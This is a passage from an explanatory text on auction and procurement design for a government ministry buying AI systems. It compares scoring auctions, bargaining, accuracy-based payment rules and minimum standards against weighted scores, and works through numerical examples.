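Asker and Cantillon compared the best scoring auction with the best form of bargaining in which the buyer deals with one supplier at a time and can't go back to an earlier one. They measured both against an efficient auction, which always chooses the supplier that brings the greatest total benefit. The best possible mechanism earns the buyer more than the efficient auction by reducing the suppliers' information rents. In the table, 100% means a procedure captures all of that extra gain, and a negative figure means the buyer does worse than in the efficient auction. The figures are for two suppliers and are averaged over many possible gaps between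 high and low fixed costs.

| How the two costs are related | Best scoring auction | Best bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| All four types equally common | 82.5% | −152.7% |
| Both costs usually high or both low | 82.3% | 55.9% |
| One cost usually high and the other low | 60.4% | −591.8% |

In the 19 main cases, the scoring auction captured between 60% and 98% of the extra gain on average, although it captured only 13% with one gap in fixed costs. Bargaining did worse on average than the efficient auction in 18 of the 19. These percentages are shares of a gain that may itself be small, so −592% need not be a large sum of money. But the ranking is clear, and the scoring auction did well across many patterns of cost.

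In the earlier case, making offers one at a time could beat an auction, because the contract couldn't specify quality and price competition favoured poor systems. Here the winner must deliver the quality it promised, so suppliers can compete without giving poor systems an advantage. Competition helps so much that bargaining improves greatly if the buyer can return to one supplier with a final offer.

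The best scoring rule depends on how common each type of supplier is, which a ministry may not know. So Asker and Cantillon also tried a crude rule that counts quality at 95% of its value to the buyer. It captured about 60% of the extra gain in cases where it changed the suppliers' chances of winning. In the other cases, it was not clearly better or worse than the efficient auction.

Scoring auctions work less well when suppliers specialise. *Procurement with specialized firms* (Boone and Schottmüller, 2015) gives an example in which one firm can supply the lowest quality for 0 and high quality for 1.44, while another can supply the lowest quality for 1 and high quality for 0.44. If the buyer pays exactly 0.44 for high quality, only the second firm can afford to accept, and it earns no rent. Specialisation can therefore save the buyer money. But in the best mechanism, a firm that offers less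 total benefit sometimes wins, and an ordinary scoring auction can't always produce that result. Boone and Schottmüller designed an auction with two scores that can, though a public buyer might find it hard to justify passing over the better offer.

### Paying for accuracy on each property

If the ministry can measure both misuse resistance and reliability after buying a system, it can separate A from B despite their equal reservation prices. Suppose A scores 0.9 on misuse resistance and 0.4 on reliability, and B scores the reverse. For each property, the ministry can use the kind of scoring rule that Shen and colleagues designed for fine-tuned models. It offers an average of 65 for a system that matches A's description, and the expected payment falls by 20 times the squared error on each property.

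An honest seller of A then makes a profit of 5. A seller of B that claims to have A is wrong by 0.5 on both properties, so its expected payment is 65 − 20 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 55, and it loses 5. The ministry no longer depends on a tie, and an extra benefit of 1 from winning would not make lying worthwhile.

If the ministry could measure only misuse resistance, the same lie would cost the seller 5 instead of 10. With the extra benefit of 1, the seller would now gain by lying. The ministry could fix this by raising the penalty, since the two systems still differ on a property it can measure. But if they differed only in how often they leak personal data, and the ministry couldn't test for that, no penalty would be large enough to separate them.

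### Minimum standards or a weighted score?

Once the ministry has a score for each property, it can set a minimum for each or combine the scores into a weighted total. Suppose it receives four bids, with scores out of 100 and prices in thousands of dollars, and values each point of the average score at $1,000.

| System | Misuse resistance | Reliability | Price | Average score minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
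| A | 95 | 45 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 95 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

A, B and C have the same average score, although A and B each have a serious weakness. The winner therefore depends on the weights. If misuse resistance counts for 55%, A wins with 72.5, against 70 for C and 67.5 for B. If it counts for 45%, B wins. No weights make C the outright winner, even though it is the most balanced of the three. A seller may therefore gain more by influencing the weights, if it can, than by improving its system.

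A minimum of 60 on both properties excludes A and B. But if the lowest price then wins, the ministry buys D, although C is worth 5 more to it after subtracting the price. A pass doesn't show how far a system is above the minimum, and sellers have no reason to do more than pass. A system that scored 59 and 99 would fail, however low its price.

Asker and Cantillon report from their earlier work that a scoring auction gives the buyer more on average than a price auction with minimum standards. This helps a buyer of AI only if the score reflects how much harm a weakness does, and a score that adds up the properties may not. Multiplying the two scores would give C 4,900 and A and B 4,275 each, so C, the balanced system, would win. The ministry could also exclude any system below 60 on either property and apply the weighted score to the rest, which would again select C.

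If a ministry sets five minimum standards and each test wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time, independently of the others, 23% of sound systems will fail at least one. An average is less sensitive to such errors because they partly cancel out. If each score is typically off by five points, the average of five scores is off by about two. But averaging also dilutes real faults, so a drop of 30 points on one property lowers the average by six. The ministry could therefore keep minimum standards for the one or two properties where a failure would be intolerable, and average the scores on the others. With two standards, about 10% of sound systems would fail by mistake.
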